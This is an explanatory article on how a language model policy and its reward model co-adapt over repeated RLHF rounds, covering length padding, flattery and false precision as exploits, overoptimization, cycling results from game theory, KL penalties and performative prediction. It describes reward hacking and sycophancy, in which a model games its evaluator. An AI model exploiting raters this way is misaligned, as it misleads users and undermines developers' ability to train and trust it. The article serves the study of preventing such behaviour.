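# Policy and evaluator co-adaptation in iterated and online feedback training

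## How feedback training becomes a loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness, for which nobody has a formula. A *rater*, who may be a person or another model, compares pairs of answers and picks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a network that scores an answer to a given prompt, so that its scores predict the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The language model in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. If developers repeat the procedure, they train the next reward model on labels of the policy's outputs and then train the policy on the new reward model's scores, so each affects the other's training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of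 Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this evaluator-policy co-adaptation.

Answer length is one example of how this loop forms. Raters pick the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter, so the reward model fitted to their choices gives long answers higher scores. Training on those scores makes the policy's answers longer, partly by padding them with repeated points, restated questions and empty phrases. Raters now see padding in every pair, get tired of it, and start to choose the shorter answer. Once developers retrain the reward model on these new choices, padding no longer raises scores, and the policy shifts again toward whatever the new reward model scores highly.

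Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) documented the first half of this story in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to open questions. The raters had preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. After training, the average answer had grown from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and when the researchers compared answers of similar length, they found only 2% of the gain in reward. The second half, in which the raters tire of padding and the reward model changes to match, is a hypothetical illustration. Much of what follows depends on whether real loops behave that way.

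### One round, step by step

A round starts with a set of prompts. For each prompt, the current policy samples two responses, and a rater says which is better. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, describes rating forms with five or eight grades, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the grades to a plain choice before training. The choice is relative, so a response can win even when both are wrong.

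The third step turns these choices into scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Solving the formula for the difference shows that a reward model with no information except which answer is longer would need a score difference of about 0.23 to reproduce the 55.7% in the WebGPT data.

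In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses, looks up their scores, and makes the responses that did better than expected more probable. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from ordinary language, so developers add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity that training maximizes is then, on average over responses:

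r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. If a response is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference, the penalty is 2.3β. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats, which is zero when the two policies are identical.

The optimal policy for this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04, so a score gap of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by e^5.7, or roughly 300. Training runs may not reach the optimum, but the arithmetic explains how a preference that is barely visible in the labels can dominate the outputs.

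### Why one round is not enough

In one-shot training, the steps above run once, and the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Suppose the starting policy's answers run from 50 to 150 tokens, and in that range longer answers usually contain more content. A reward model can fit the labels well with a rule that adds points for every token. The rule still adds points at 400 tokens, even though no rater judged an answer that long.

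More labels on the starting policy's responses do not necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the reward model is too simple to match human judgment exactly, so its best parameters depend on which responses it has to fit. The best parameters for the starting policy's responses generally differ from the best parameters for the responses the policy gives after some training. Unlimited labels on the old responses only bring the reward model closer to the first set of parameters, so the scores and the direction of training that follows from them stay wrong, however much data there is. Unlimited labels would in principle close the gap if the reward model were flexible enough to match the raters everywhere, but in practice neither such a model nor unlimited labels are available.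 In a toy problem with a very small reward model, Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward model was accurate on the first policy's samples but quickly lost accuracy as the policy changed, and that the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

Researchers call this pattern *overoptimization*. Past some point in training, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring this with human raters is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with a large fixed model, a *gold reward model*, and trained policies against a smaller model fitted to its labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes their finding that enough optimization against the imperfect model can lower performance under the gold one.

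The KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and Ackermann and colleagues consider this its main purpose. But the penalty depends only on the size of a shift, not its direction, so a small change of tone that pleases raters may incur very little penalty. Wang and colleagues report that severe overoptimization routinely occurs even under strict KL constraints.

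The natural remedy is to ask raters about the policy's new responses, which turns the procedure into a loop. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the theory, divides the field into offline RLHF, which uses one fixed collection of preferences, and online RLHF, in which developers gather more preferences as training proceeds. One form of online RLHF is *iterated RLHF*. In each round, developers collect labels on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. According to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), modern deployments use this variant. Another form, *online feedback training*, shortens the rounds until the labels and reward model are updated almost continuously as the policy changes.

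*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early experiment near the continuous end of the range between one-shot and continuous feedback training. Over two million training episodes, the researchers kept at least a thousand label requests open with their raters at all times, and they retrained the reward model 19 times after first fitting it. One-shot training is the limiting case, in which every label arrives before policy training begins.

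### The choices that define a loop

Two developers who both say they run iterated RLHF may have built quite different systems. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents the loop as an algorithm and marks the choices it leaves open.

After several rounds of feedback training, developers have several sets of labels, each on the outputs of a different policy. They can fit the next reward model to the newest set only, to all the sets pooled, or to a fixed-size sample drawn from all of them. A reward model fitted only to the newest labels reflects the current policy. But if padding has vanished from the newest responses, those labels contain no evidence against it, and the next reward model may reward it again. Pooling keeps the old evidence, but it takes more training compute each round and makes the reward model reflect a mixture of every policy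 so far. In simulation, pooling did much better. Developers can also keep the old reward models and average their scores or take the lowest.

Developers must also choose where the policy starts each round. It can start from the supervised fine-tuned model, which was trained to imitate example answers before any RLHF, from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of the two. Returning to the supervised model discards both the unwanted behavior and the useful training from earlier rounds. Continuing from the previous policy keeps both, and Wolf and colleagues warn that some of the unwanted behavior may then be impossible to unlearn. Developers face a similar choice with the reference policy for the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues update it to the latest policy after each refit of the reward model, which limits how far the policy can move in a single stage but not over the whole run.

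Finally, developers decide how long to train the policy between retrainings of the evaluator, which in effect sets how fast the policy learns relative to the evaluator. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps each. The longer the interval, the further the policy gets from the responses that raters have judged. Retraining the evaluator after every policy update would avoid this, but Ackermann and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible. Human labeling also limits how often developers can retrain. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks.

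### Two layers of judgment and two faults

The judging side as a whole, raters and reward model together, is the *evaluator*. It has two layers, and each can fail without the other. Suppose one could put three numbers on a common scale for any response: its true quality *q*, the approval *h* that raters would give it, and the reward model's score *r*. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the true objective and the score the proxy gap. It splits into two parts:

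q − r = (q − h) + (h − r)

The part h − r is *reward model error*, which occurs when the reward model mispredicts what raters want. In the WebGPT experiment, raters only slightly preferred longer responses, but the reward model exaggerated this preference. Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between length and the reward model's score among responses to the same prompt, while the model agreed with the raters on only 61.5% of pairs. Fresh labels can expose this kind of error, because raters would reject many of the responses that score too high, and retraining on those labels can correct it.

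The part q − h is *rater error*, the raters' misjudgment of the response. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Lambert traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of truth, to rater biases that the labeling instructions often don't mention. Retraining doesn't correct rater error, because a reward model that predicts such raters perfectly gives padding and flattery the same advantage the raters do, and every new batch of labels shows that advantage again. In the opening example, padding disappears only because the raters learn to recognize it.

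The two faults also require different tests. Comparing the reward model's scores with new judgments from the same raters reveals reward model error. Rater error can be found only with a standard from outside the loop, such as an answer key or an expert with more time. A simulation that uses a gold reward model for both the labels and the final measure of quality can therefore test only for reward model error, since its rater error is zero by construction.

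*Rater-directed behavior* means features of the output that raise the rater's approval without raising the quality the rater is meant to judge. Padding and flattery are the standard cases. The term excludes extra length that carries content the reader needs. It also excludes garbled strings that score well with the reward model but that any rater would reject, because these reflect a gap in the reward model only. The term implies no intent. PPO makes high-scoring responses more probable regardless of why they scored well, so even a policy with no representation of a rater would drift toward padding under the pressures described above.

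### Where the loop can lead

Wolf and colleagues open their study with three possibilities. The first is that iterated RLHF may fix overoptimization. In the length example, the retrained reward model would stop rewarding padding, no other exploit would replace it, and further rounds would change little. The second is that iteration may only delay the problem, with each retraining bringing a period of real improvement before the policy again reaches responses that the reward model misjudges. The third is that exploitation may keep recurring in different forms. Padding might give way to another feature that the evaluator overvalues, and might return once the training data no longer includes labels that penalize it.

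Research on length bias offers suggestive evidence for the last possibility. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using concise correct answers, wordy correct answers and incorrect answers. An older model favored the wordy correct answers over the concise ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Because these are separate models from different developers, the reversal only resembles a cycle.

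In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied the policy's side by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. At the heaviest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty had caused the damage. The experiment had no second round of labels, but Lamparth and colleagues argue that developers who refine a reward one bias at a time can move a bias to a new place in each round, and that the moved bias then becomes the next round's target.

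## When the two sides should cycle

In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened the policy's answers and made them overconfident. Another round of labels might have corrected the overconfidence, with or without producing a new fault. The theory of learning in games treats the policy and the evaluator as two players who keep adjusting to each other, and it gives conditions under which play settles, cycles or drifts to an extreme. Most of its results concern *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so how far they apply depends on how well that description fits a training loop.

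### What each side optimizes

Policy training raises the average score of the responses minus the KL penalty. Reward model training lowers a prediction error, which is small when the Bradley-Terry formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices.

Training the reward model to reduce its prediction error does not make it the policy's adversary. Adding five points to every score raises the policy's average reward by five but leaves the prediction error unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between scores. In a zero-sum game, the reward model would lose five points. Training may even push both in the same direction, as it does when raters enjoy flattery.

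The game is close to zero-sum if developers reward the evaluator for catching the policy. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for producing realistic images, work this way. A generator network produces samples while a discriminator network learns to tell them from real data (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019, *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*).

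The same conflict can arise with an ordinary reward model if raters dislike every exploit but the reward model can penalize only some of them at a time. Its labels may cover only the exploit that the last policy used, or the network may be too small to distinguish all the exploits from good answers.

### A game with two exploits

Suppose every answer contains one of two exploits. The policy uses flattery with probability *p*, and otherwise false precision, such as a forecast given to two decimal places without evidence for that precision. The evaluator can penalize only one exploit at a time. It penalizes flattery with probability *q* and false precision otherwise. The policy scores 1 if its exploit goes unpenalized and 0 otherwise.

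| | Evaluator penalizes flattery | Evaluator penalizes false precision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy flatters | 0 | 1 |
| Policy uses false precision | 1 | 0 |

The policy's average payoff is therefore

u = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq

We assume for now that raters would reject both exploits. Every unpenalized exploit is then an answer that the reward model scores higher than the raters would, so *u* is also the reward model's error rate. Lowering that error lowers the policy's payoff equally, which makes the game zero-sum even though no one designed it to be adversarial.

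The policy can earn q by using only false precision or 1 − q by using only flattery, so its best payoff is the larger of the two. The evaluator keeps that payoff as low as possible by setting q to one half, and then the policy earns one half whatever it does. By the same reasoning, a policy with p at one half earns one half whatever the evaluator does. This pair of strategies is the *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing alone. The policy's payoff there, one half, is the *value* of the game.

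If the evaluator can penalize k of n exploits at a time, the same argument gives a value of 1 − k/n. For example, an evaluator that can penalize one exploit in ten lets 90% of them through at equilibrium.

If raters instead approve of flattery but still reject false precision, penalizing flattery becomes a mistake. The reward model then wrongly penalizes a flattering answer with probability pq and wrongly leaves a falsely precise one unpenalized with probability (1 − p)q, for a total error rate of q. Reward model training therefore pushes q to zero regardless of what the policy does, and policy training pushes p to one. The game settles with flattery in every answer and a payoff of 1. So a training loop can be free of cycles because its raters approve of the exploit, and the absence of cycles alone is weak evidence that retraining has worked.

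### Why small steps go round in a circle

Go back to raters who reject both exploits, and let training move each side a small step at a time, both at once, in the direction that improves its own payoff. The slope of u with respect to p is 1 − 2q, so policy training raises p whenever the evaluator penalizes flattery less than half the time. The slope with respect to q is 1 − 2p, and the evaluator moves against it. With a step size of η:

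p_new = p + η(1 − 2q)

q_new = q + η(2p − 1)

Measuring from the equilibrium makes this easier to read. With a = p − ½ and b = q − ½, the updates become

a_new = a − 2ηb

b_new = b + 2ηa

When the two expressions are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, leaving

a_new² + b_new² = (1 + 4η²)(a² + b²)

For a step of 0.1 the factor is 1.04, so the distance from equilibrium grows by √1.04, or about 2% a step. Each step also turns the point (a, b) by arctan(0.2), about 0.197 radians, and a full turn takes about 32 steps. Starting from 60% flattery and even penalties, play runs as follows:

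| Step | Flattery, p | Penalty on flattery, q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Flattery starts out slightly too common, so the penalty on it climbs. By step 8, flattery is back to half of all answers, but the penalty has reached 0.62, so policy training keeps cutting flattery until false precision dominates. The evaluator then shifts its penalties to false precision, and flattery becomes the better exploit again. By step 32, it is more common than it was at the start. Each cycle ends about 87% further from equilibrium than it began. At step 86, the penalty on flattery reaches zero.

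With infinitely small steps, play would stay on a circle around the equilibrium. Each finite step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle, so play gradually spirals away from the equilibrium.

If the players instead take turns, with the second responding to the first's new strategy, play stays within bounds and keeps cycling, provided the gradient steps are not too large. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved this in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. In the example, their condition allows steps up to 1. Their proof finds a quantity that stays constant during play. For a step of 0.1, this quantity is a² + b² − 0.2ab, so from the same start the distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.095 and 0.105.

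Developers usually alternate between training the policy and refitting the reward model, so their loops may be closer to a cycle of steady size than to an outward spiral. But thousands of PPO updates between refits can amount to a very large step.

### How general the cycling is

Other payoff tables produce the circle too. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyzed a family of learning rules called *follow the regularized leader*. A player using one of these rules keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, then converts the totals into probabilities with a fixed smoothing formula. The family includes gradient steps and *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of the learning rate times the action's latest payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

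Their main theorem covers two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players use every action, as in the example. In continuous time, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called *Poincaré recurrence*. The proof shows that learning preserves the volume of any set of starting points, measured in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so the set can't shrink to a single resting point. It also shows that the paths stay bounded because learning conserves a quantity, much as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy. In the example, this quantity is the squared distance from equilibrium. The theorem still holds if each player uses a different rule from the family, or if either player's payoffs are rescaled. If each caught exploit counted three times as much for the evaluator, play in the example would trace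 an ellipse.

Actual training moves in discrete steps, which makes matters worse when both sides move at once. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that play under multiplicative weights moves away from an equilibrium of this kind and toward the boundary, where some actions have probability zero. This happens even if the steps shrink over time or the two players use different step sizes. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) also found convergence to the boundary for any constant step. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studied gradient steps of fixed size in games with two actions a side, and showed that after finitely many steps at least one player is always playing a single action with certainty.

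These theorems are about probabilities, but training a neural network changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting weights. Flokas and colleagues studied games in which each player's parameters pass through a nonlinear function before the zero-sum game takes place. They found that when each side has two actions, play is typically periodic in continuous time and moves outward in discrete steps, as before. They also found a new kind of stopping point, where small changes to a network's parameters no longer affect its output and training halts without reaching an equilibrium of the underlying game. A developer therefore can't assume that a training loop has reached equilibrium just because it has stopped changing.

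### When the cycle disappears

The rotation depends on the evaluator having to choose. Let it penalize flattery with probability *s* and false precision with probability *t*, with no link between the two. The policy's payoff becomes

u = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − t)

The slope in s is −p and the slope in t is −(1 − p), so evaluator training raises both penalties as long as both exploits occur. Once both penalties reach one, every exploit has a payoff of zero and policy training no longer pushes p up or down. The original game cycled only because s + t was restricted to 1.

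An evaluator may also fall between these cases, where s and t must add up to some number B between 1 and 2. The slopes that drive the rotation are then the same as before, and the value drops to 1 − B/2. Better coverage therefore reduces what the policy gains from exploits, but the cycle continues until coverage is complete. With complete coverage, broad penalties may also fall on deserved praise and on figures that really are precise, a drawback the toy game omits.

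The toy game also omits an honest answer. Suppose the policy can give one, and that it earns a fixed payoff *h* whatever the evaluator penalizes. A second theorem by Mertikopoulos and colleagues covers games like this, in which some actions are not played in any equilibrium. If the players use follow the regularized leader in continuous time, and the smoothing formula meets a mild condition, the probability of those actions goes to zero from any starting point.

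With the original evaluator, which can penalize one exploit of two, the dividing line is h = ½. If honest answers earn more than that, both exploits disappear. If they earn less, honest answers disappear and the two exploits cycle indefinitely. With n exploits and k penalties, the dividing line is 1 − k/n, so an evaluator that covers one exploit in ten has to give honest answers at least 90% of what an undetected exploit earns. Whether rater-directed behavior dies out in this model therefore depends on how the payoff for honest answers compares with the payoff for exploits, and a developer can work on either.

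### Retraining on the latest round or on all of them

Suppose that, instead of taking small steps, each side trains all the way to its best response before the other moves, and that developers fit each reward model only to the latest round of labels. In round one, the policy flatters. Flattery is the only fault in the labeled responses, so the new reward model penalizes it but ignores false precision. The policy switches to false precision, the next reward model penalizes that instead, and the policy returns to flattery. The policy earns 1 in every round, twice the value of the game. Both p and q average exactly one half over the rounds, so someone looking only at averages would think that play had reached equilibrium.

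Pooling the history can do better. In the classical version, *fictitious play*, each player responds to the average of everything the other has done so far. George Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way to compute solutions to games. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that it works for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, whether the players move simultaneously or in turn. As play continues, the most that either player could get against the other's average past play approaches the value of the game, which is one half in the example.

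In the example, suppose both sides choose at the same time, and the records start with an extra half-round of flattery and an extra half-round of penalties on flattery to break ties. In round one, the policy uses false precision because flattery has more penalties on record. The evaluator penalizes flattery because it has more uses on record, so the exploit succeeds. The evaluator then catches the exploit for two rounds, misses it for three, catches it for four, misses it for five, and so on. The policy has succeeded 25 times (45%) after 55 rounds and 100 times (48%) after 210.

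In a training loop, fictitious play corresponds to fitting the reward model to pooled labels and training the policy against the average of all past reward models. Pooling labels alone may not be enough. If the reward model penalizes only the exploit that is more common in the pool, a policy trained against the newest reward model can still use the other exploit every time and earn 1. If the reward model penalizes each exploit in proportion to its share of the pool, the policy keeps switching to the rarer one, the shares even out, and its payoff falls toward one half. Experiments are needed to determine how pooling performs in real training.

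Convergence can also be extremely slow. Daskalakis and Pan studied a game in which one player earns 1 for matching the other's choice among n options, much as an evaluator might be able to penalize only one of n exploits. They showed that under some tie-breaking rules the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/n) after t rounds. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many rounds with two exploits and about a thousand times as many with ten, which is probably more than any developer would run.

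Robinson's guarantee also depends on the game being zero-sum. In 1964 Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, described a game with three actions a side and three possible outcomes:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | C | B |
| Row 2 | B | A | C |
| Row 3 | C | B | A |

The row player likes A best, then B, then C. The column player likes B best, then A, then C. Play starts at row 1, column 1, where the outcome is A. The column player prefers B, so it moves to column 3. The row player then moves to row 3 to get A back, the column player moves to column 2, and play passes through all six A and B cells before returning to the start. The equilibrium gives every action a probability of one third, but under fictitious play the average strategies keep circling it without converging. Berger describes the result as an asymptotically stable limit cycle, which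 means that nearby paths converge to it.

Shapley's players cycle even though they agree that C is the worst outcome. This matters for feedback training, where the two sides' interests conflict only partly. Raters who catch some exploits and enjoy others create a game that is neither zero-sum nor fully cooperative, and no general theorem guarantees that pooling will make even the averages converge in such games. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* shows that a long memory can do harm. It constructs games in which players would gain by coordinating but fail to do so under fictitious play. Learning rules that eventually forget old actions and add a little randomness succeed in those games with probability one.

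### The average and the model that ships

When game theorists say that learning converges in zero-sum games, they usually mean that the players' average strategies converge, which can happen even when play cycles or spirals as described above. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best single fixed action in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game are no-regret learners, their strategies averaged over time approach an equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2019) prove both this convergence and the outward spiral for the same process. Total regret after T steps grows only in proportion to √T, so regret per step goes to zero and the average strategies converge to the equilibrium, even though the strategies played at each step move to the edge.

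Developers, however, ship the *last iterate*, the policy as it stands when training stops, rather than an average over rounds. In the fictitious-play example, the policy uses only false precision for three rounds, then only flattery for seven, then false precision for eleven and flattery for fifteen. A developer who stopped after round 30 would release a model that flatters in every answer, and one who stopped after round 50 would release a model that instead invents decimals in every answer. Users of successive versions would notice these large swings, even though flattery's share of all rounds so far would fall only from 53% to 44%.

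A developer could in principle deploy the average. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) presents an algorithm that returns the average of all its steps as the solution, and Flokas and colleagues suggest choosing from a distribution over network parameters. For a language model, this would mean keeping every old checkpoint and picking one at random for each request. Averaging the checkpoints' weights into one network would take fewer resources, but it would not generally average their behavior. In the toy game, deploying the average would still give a policy that exploits the evaluator in every answer and succeeds half the time.

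The averages are also less reliable if the game itself changes. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies games whose payoffs vary on a repeating schedule, much as the mix of prompts might vary from weekdays to weekends, while the equilibrium stays fixed. Play remained recurrent, but the average strategies could miss the equilibrium even in very simple cases. Average payoffs still converged in the two-player matrix games it analyzes.

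Some learning rules do bring the last iterate to equilibrium. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved this for an *optimistic* form of multiplicative weights in zero-sum games, following similar results for gradient steps. An optimistic gradient step uses twice the current slope minus the previous one, which accounts for where the opponent is heading. In the flattery game with η = 0.1, optimistic steps by both sides shrink the distance from equilibrium by about 2% a step, whereas ordinary simultaneous steps increase it by about 2%. The standard feedback pipeline does not include this correction.

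### Regularization as a brake

The pipeline does include a KL penalty, which can have a similar effect. Suppose that in addition to its usual step, policy training pulls p back toward one half with strength λ:

p_new = p + η[(1 − 2q) − λ(p − ½)]

The evaluator's update is unchanged. In continuous time the squared distance from equilibrium now changes at the rate −2λa², so any positive pull makes the path spiral inward. With discrete steps the pull must also outweigh the outward drift caused by stepping along the tangent. For λ below 4 the path still rotates, and its distance from equilibrium changes by an average factor of √(1 − ηλ + 4η²) per step over a turn. That factor is below one when λ exceeds 4η, or 0.4 for a step size of 0.1. With that step size and λ = 1, the distance shrinks by about 3% per step.

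The argument also applies to other zero-sum games in which each side's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. The terms that cause the rotation cancel in the same way, and play converges if both sides are steadily pulled toward some fixed point and the steps are small enough. In the theorems of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, *regularization* means something different. It determines how accumulated payoffs translate into probabilities but adds no new pull in each round, so it does not stop the cycling.

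A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy pulls the policy toward that reference in every round. If the reference uses the two exploits equally often, the divergence is close to 2(p − ½)² near p = ½, and a penalty of weight β acts like a pull of strength 4β. The threshold in the example then becomes β > 0.1. This value depends on the example's payoffs of 0 and 1 and its step size, so it isn't a guide to suitable values in practice.

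If the reference policy favors one exploit, the pull toward that policy shifts the evaluator's penalties, but p still settles at one half, provided the shift leaves q between zero and one. With λ = 1 and a reference that flatters in only 20% of answers, q settles at 0.35. This outcome is stable under retraining, but half of all exploits still get through. The pull stops the alternation between flattery and false precision without making either less rewarding on average.

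The penalty's restraint on the policy also depends on the reference staying fixed. If developers reset the reference to the latest policy after every refit, as Ackermann and colleagues do, and train to the optimum each time, every new policy is the previous one multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. This update is multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1/β. Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that play under this rule moves away from equilibrium. Their theorem assumes a zero-sum game, simultaneous moves and an evaluator that learns by a similar rule, so it does not directly predict what a real loop will do. Still, a penalty that limits how far the policy moves within each round can leave it free to cycle over many rounds.

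## When repeated retraining settles, and what remains when it does

In the flattery game, a strong enough pull toward a fixed reference policy made play settle, but half of all exploits still got through. That analysis treated the evaluator as a player with its own payoff. One can also treat the reward model as an ordinary predictor that affects the data developers next fit it to. This view needs no assumption that the policy and evaluator have opposed interests, and it gives a condition for settling that depends on how strongly the data respond to the model.

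### A predictor that changes its own data

Suppose a bank predicts that a loan applicant will probably default, and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) use this example to introduce predictions that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ), deploying the new model, and repeating. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model.

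Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF fits this description. Here θ denotes the reward model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of labeled responses from a policy trained against that model.

The basic framework assumes that the environment has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). A feedback loop meets this assumption if developers restart the policy from the supervised model every round and the raters don't change with experience. If the policy continues from the previous round, the data depend on every earlier reward model as well as the current one.

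### The condition for convergence

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities.

*Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work (probability mass times distance carried) needed to turn one distribution into the other.

The *strong convexity* of the loss, γ, is its smallest upward curvature in any direction. If γ is positive, the loss has a single minimum.

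*Smoothness*, L, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data points change.

Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ / L

Changing the deployed parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εL. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this change moves the minimum by at most εL/γ. If εL/γ is below one, each round of retraining brings any two starting points closer together, so the distance to the stable point shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

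Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In the simplest example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predictions of 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. A policy trained all the way to its best response can alternate in the same way, as it did between the two exploits in the flattery game.

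### What neural reward models break

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, let alone strongly convex. Strong convexity can fail even for a simple reward model, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences and so does not change when every score rises by the same amount.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by measuring everything in terms of the model's predictions. Squared error, for instance, is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the network's weights. However, they need a stricter condition on the data. They measure shifts with the χ² divergence, which is infinite if the new data include responses that had zero probability before. Their guarantee is also slightly weaker for real networks, where retraining gets close to a stable classifier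 but may not reach it.

Sensitivity is probably the bigger obstacle in RLHF. Wolf and colleagues argue that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds, so the sensitivity condition generally fails and the theorem no longer guarantees convergence at a steady rate. By the formula for the optimal policy, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04, raising the score gap between two responses by 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring one by e^2.5, or about 12. With β = 0.4, the same change multiplies them by only about 1.28. So a heavier KL penalty makes the data less sensitive to the reward model. A loop that violates the condition may still settle, because the condition is sufficient for settling but not necessary.

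### One cue, refitted every round

Let *c* be the credit that the reward model gives to a single cue, such as length. Suppose that raters who have seen no effect of training would justify a credit of 1, and that their valuation shifts by *e* for each unit of credit the reward model gives, because the policy then uses the cue more. Refitting gives

c_next = 1 + e·c

*e* is negative if raters tire of the cue and positive if they come to expect it. With squared error, γ and L are equal and the sensitivity is |*e*|, so the theorem's condition becomes |*e*| < 1. The stable credit is 1/(1 − *e*), and each round multiplies the distance from it by *e*.

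The three loops below all start with zero credit. In the last column, developers refit on the labels from all past rounds, so the new credit is 1 plus *e* times the average past credit.

| Round | e = −0.5, latest labels | e = −1.2, latest labels | e = −1.2, all labels pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.625 | −0.488 | 0.448 |
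| 5 | 0.688 | 1.586 | 0.451 |
| Stable credit | 0.667 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

In the first loop, raters partly turn against the cue, and the credit settles at two thirds. In the second, they overreact. A stable credit exists, but each refit overshoots it by 20% more than the last, so the reward model alternates between rewarding and penalizing length. Pooling data across rounds fixes this because each new round makes up a smaller share of the data, which damps the overreaction.

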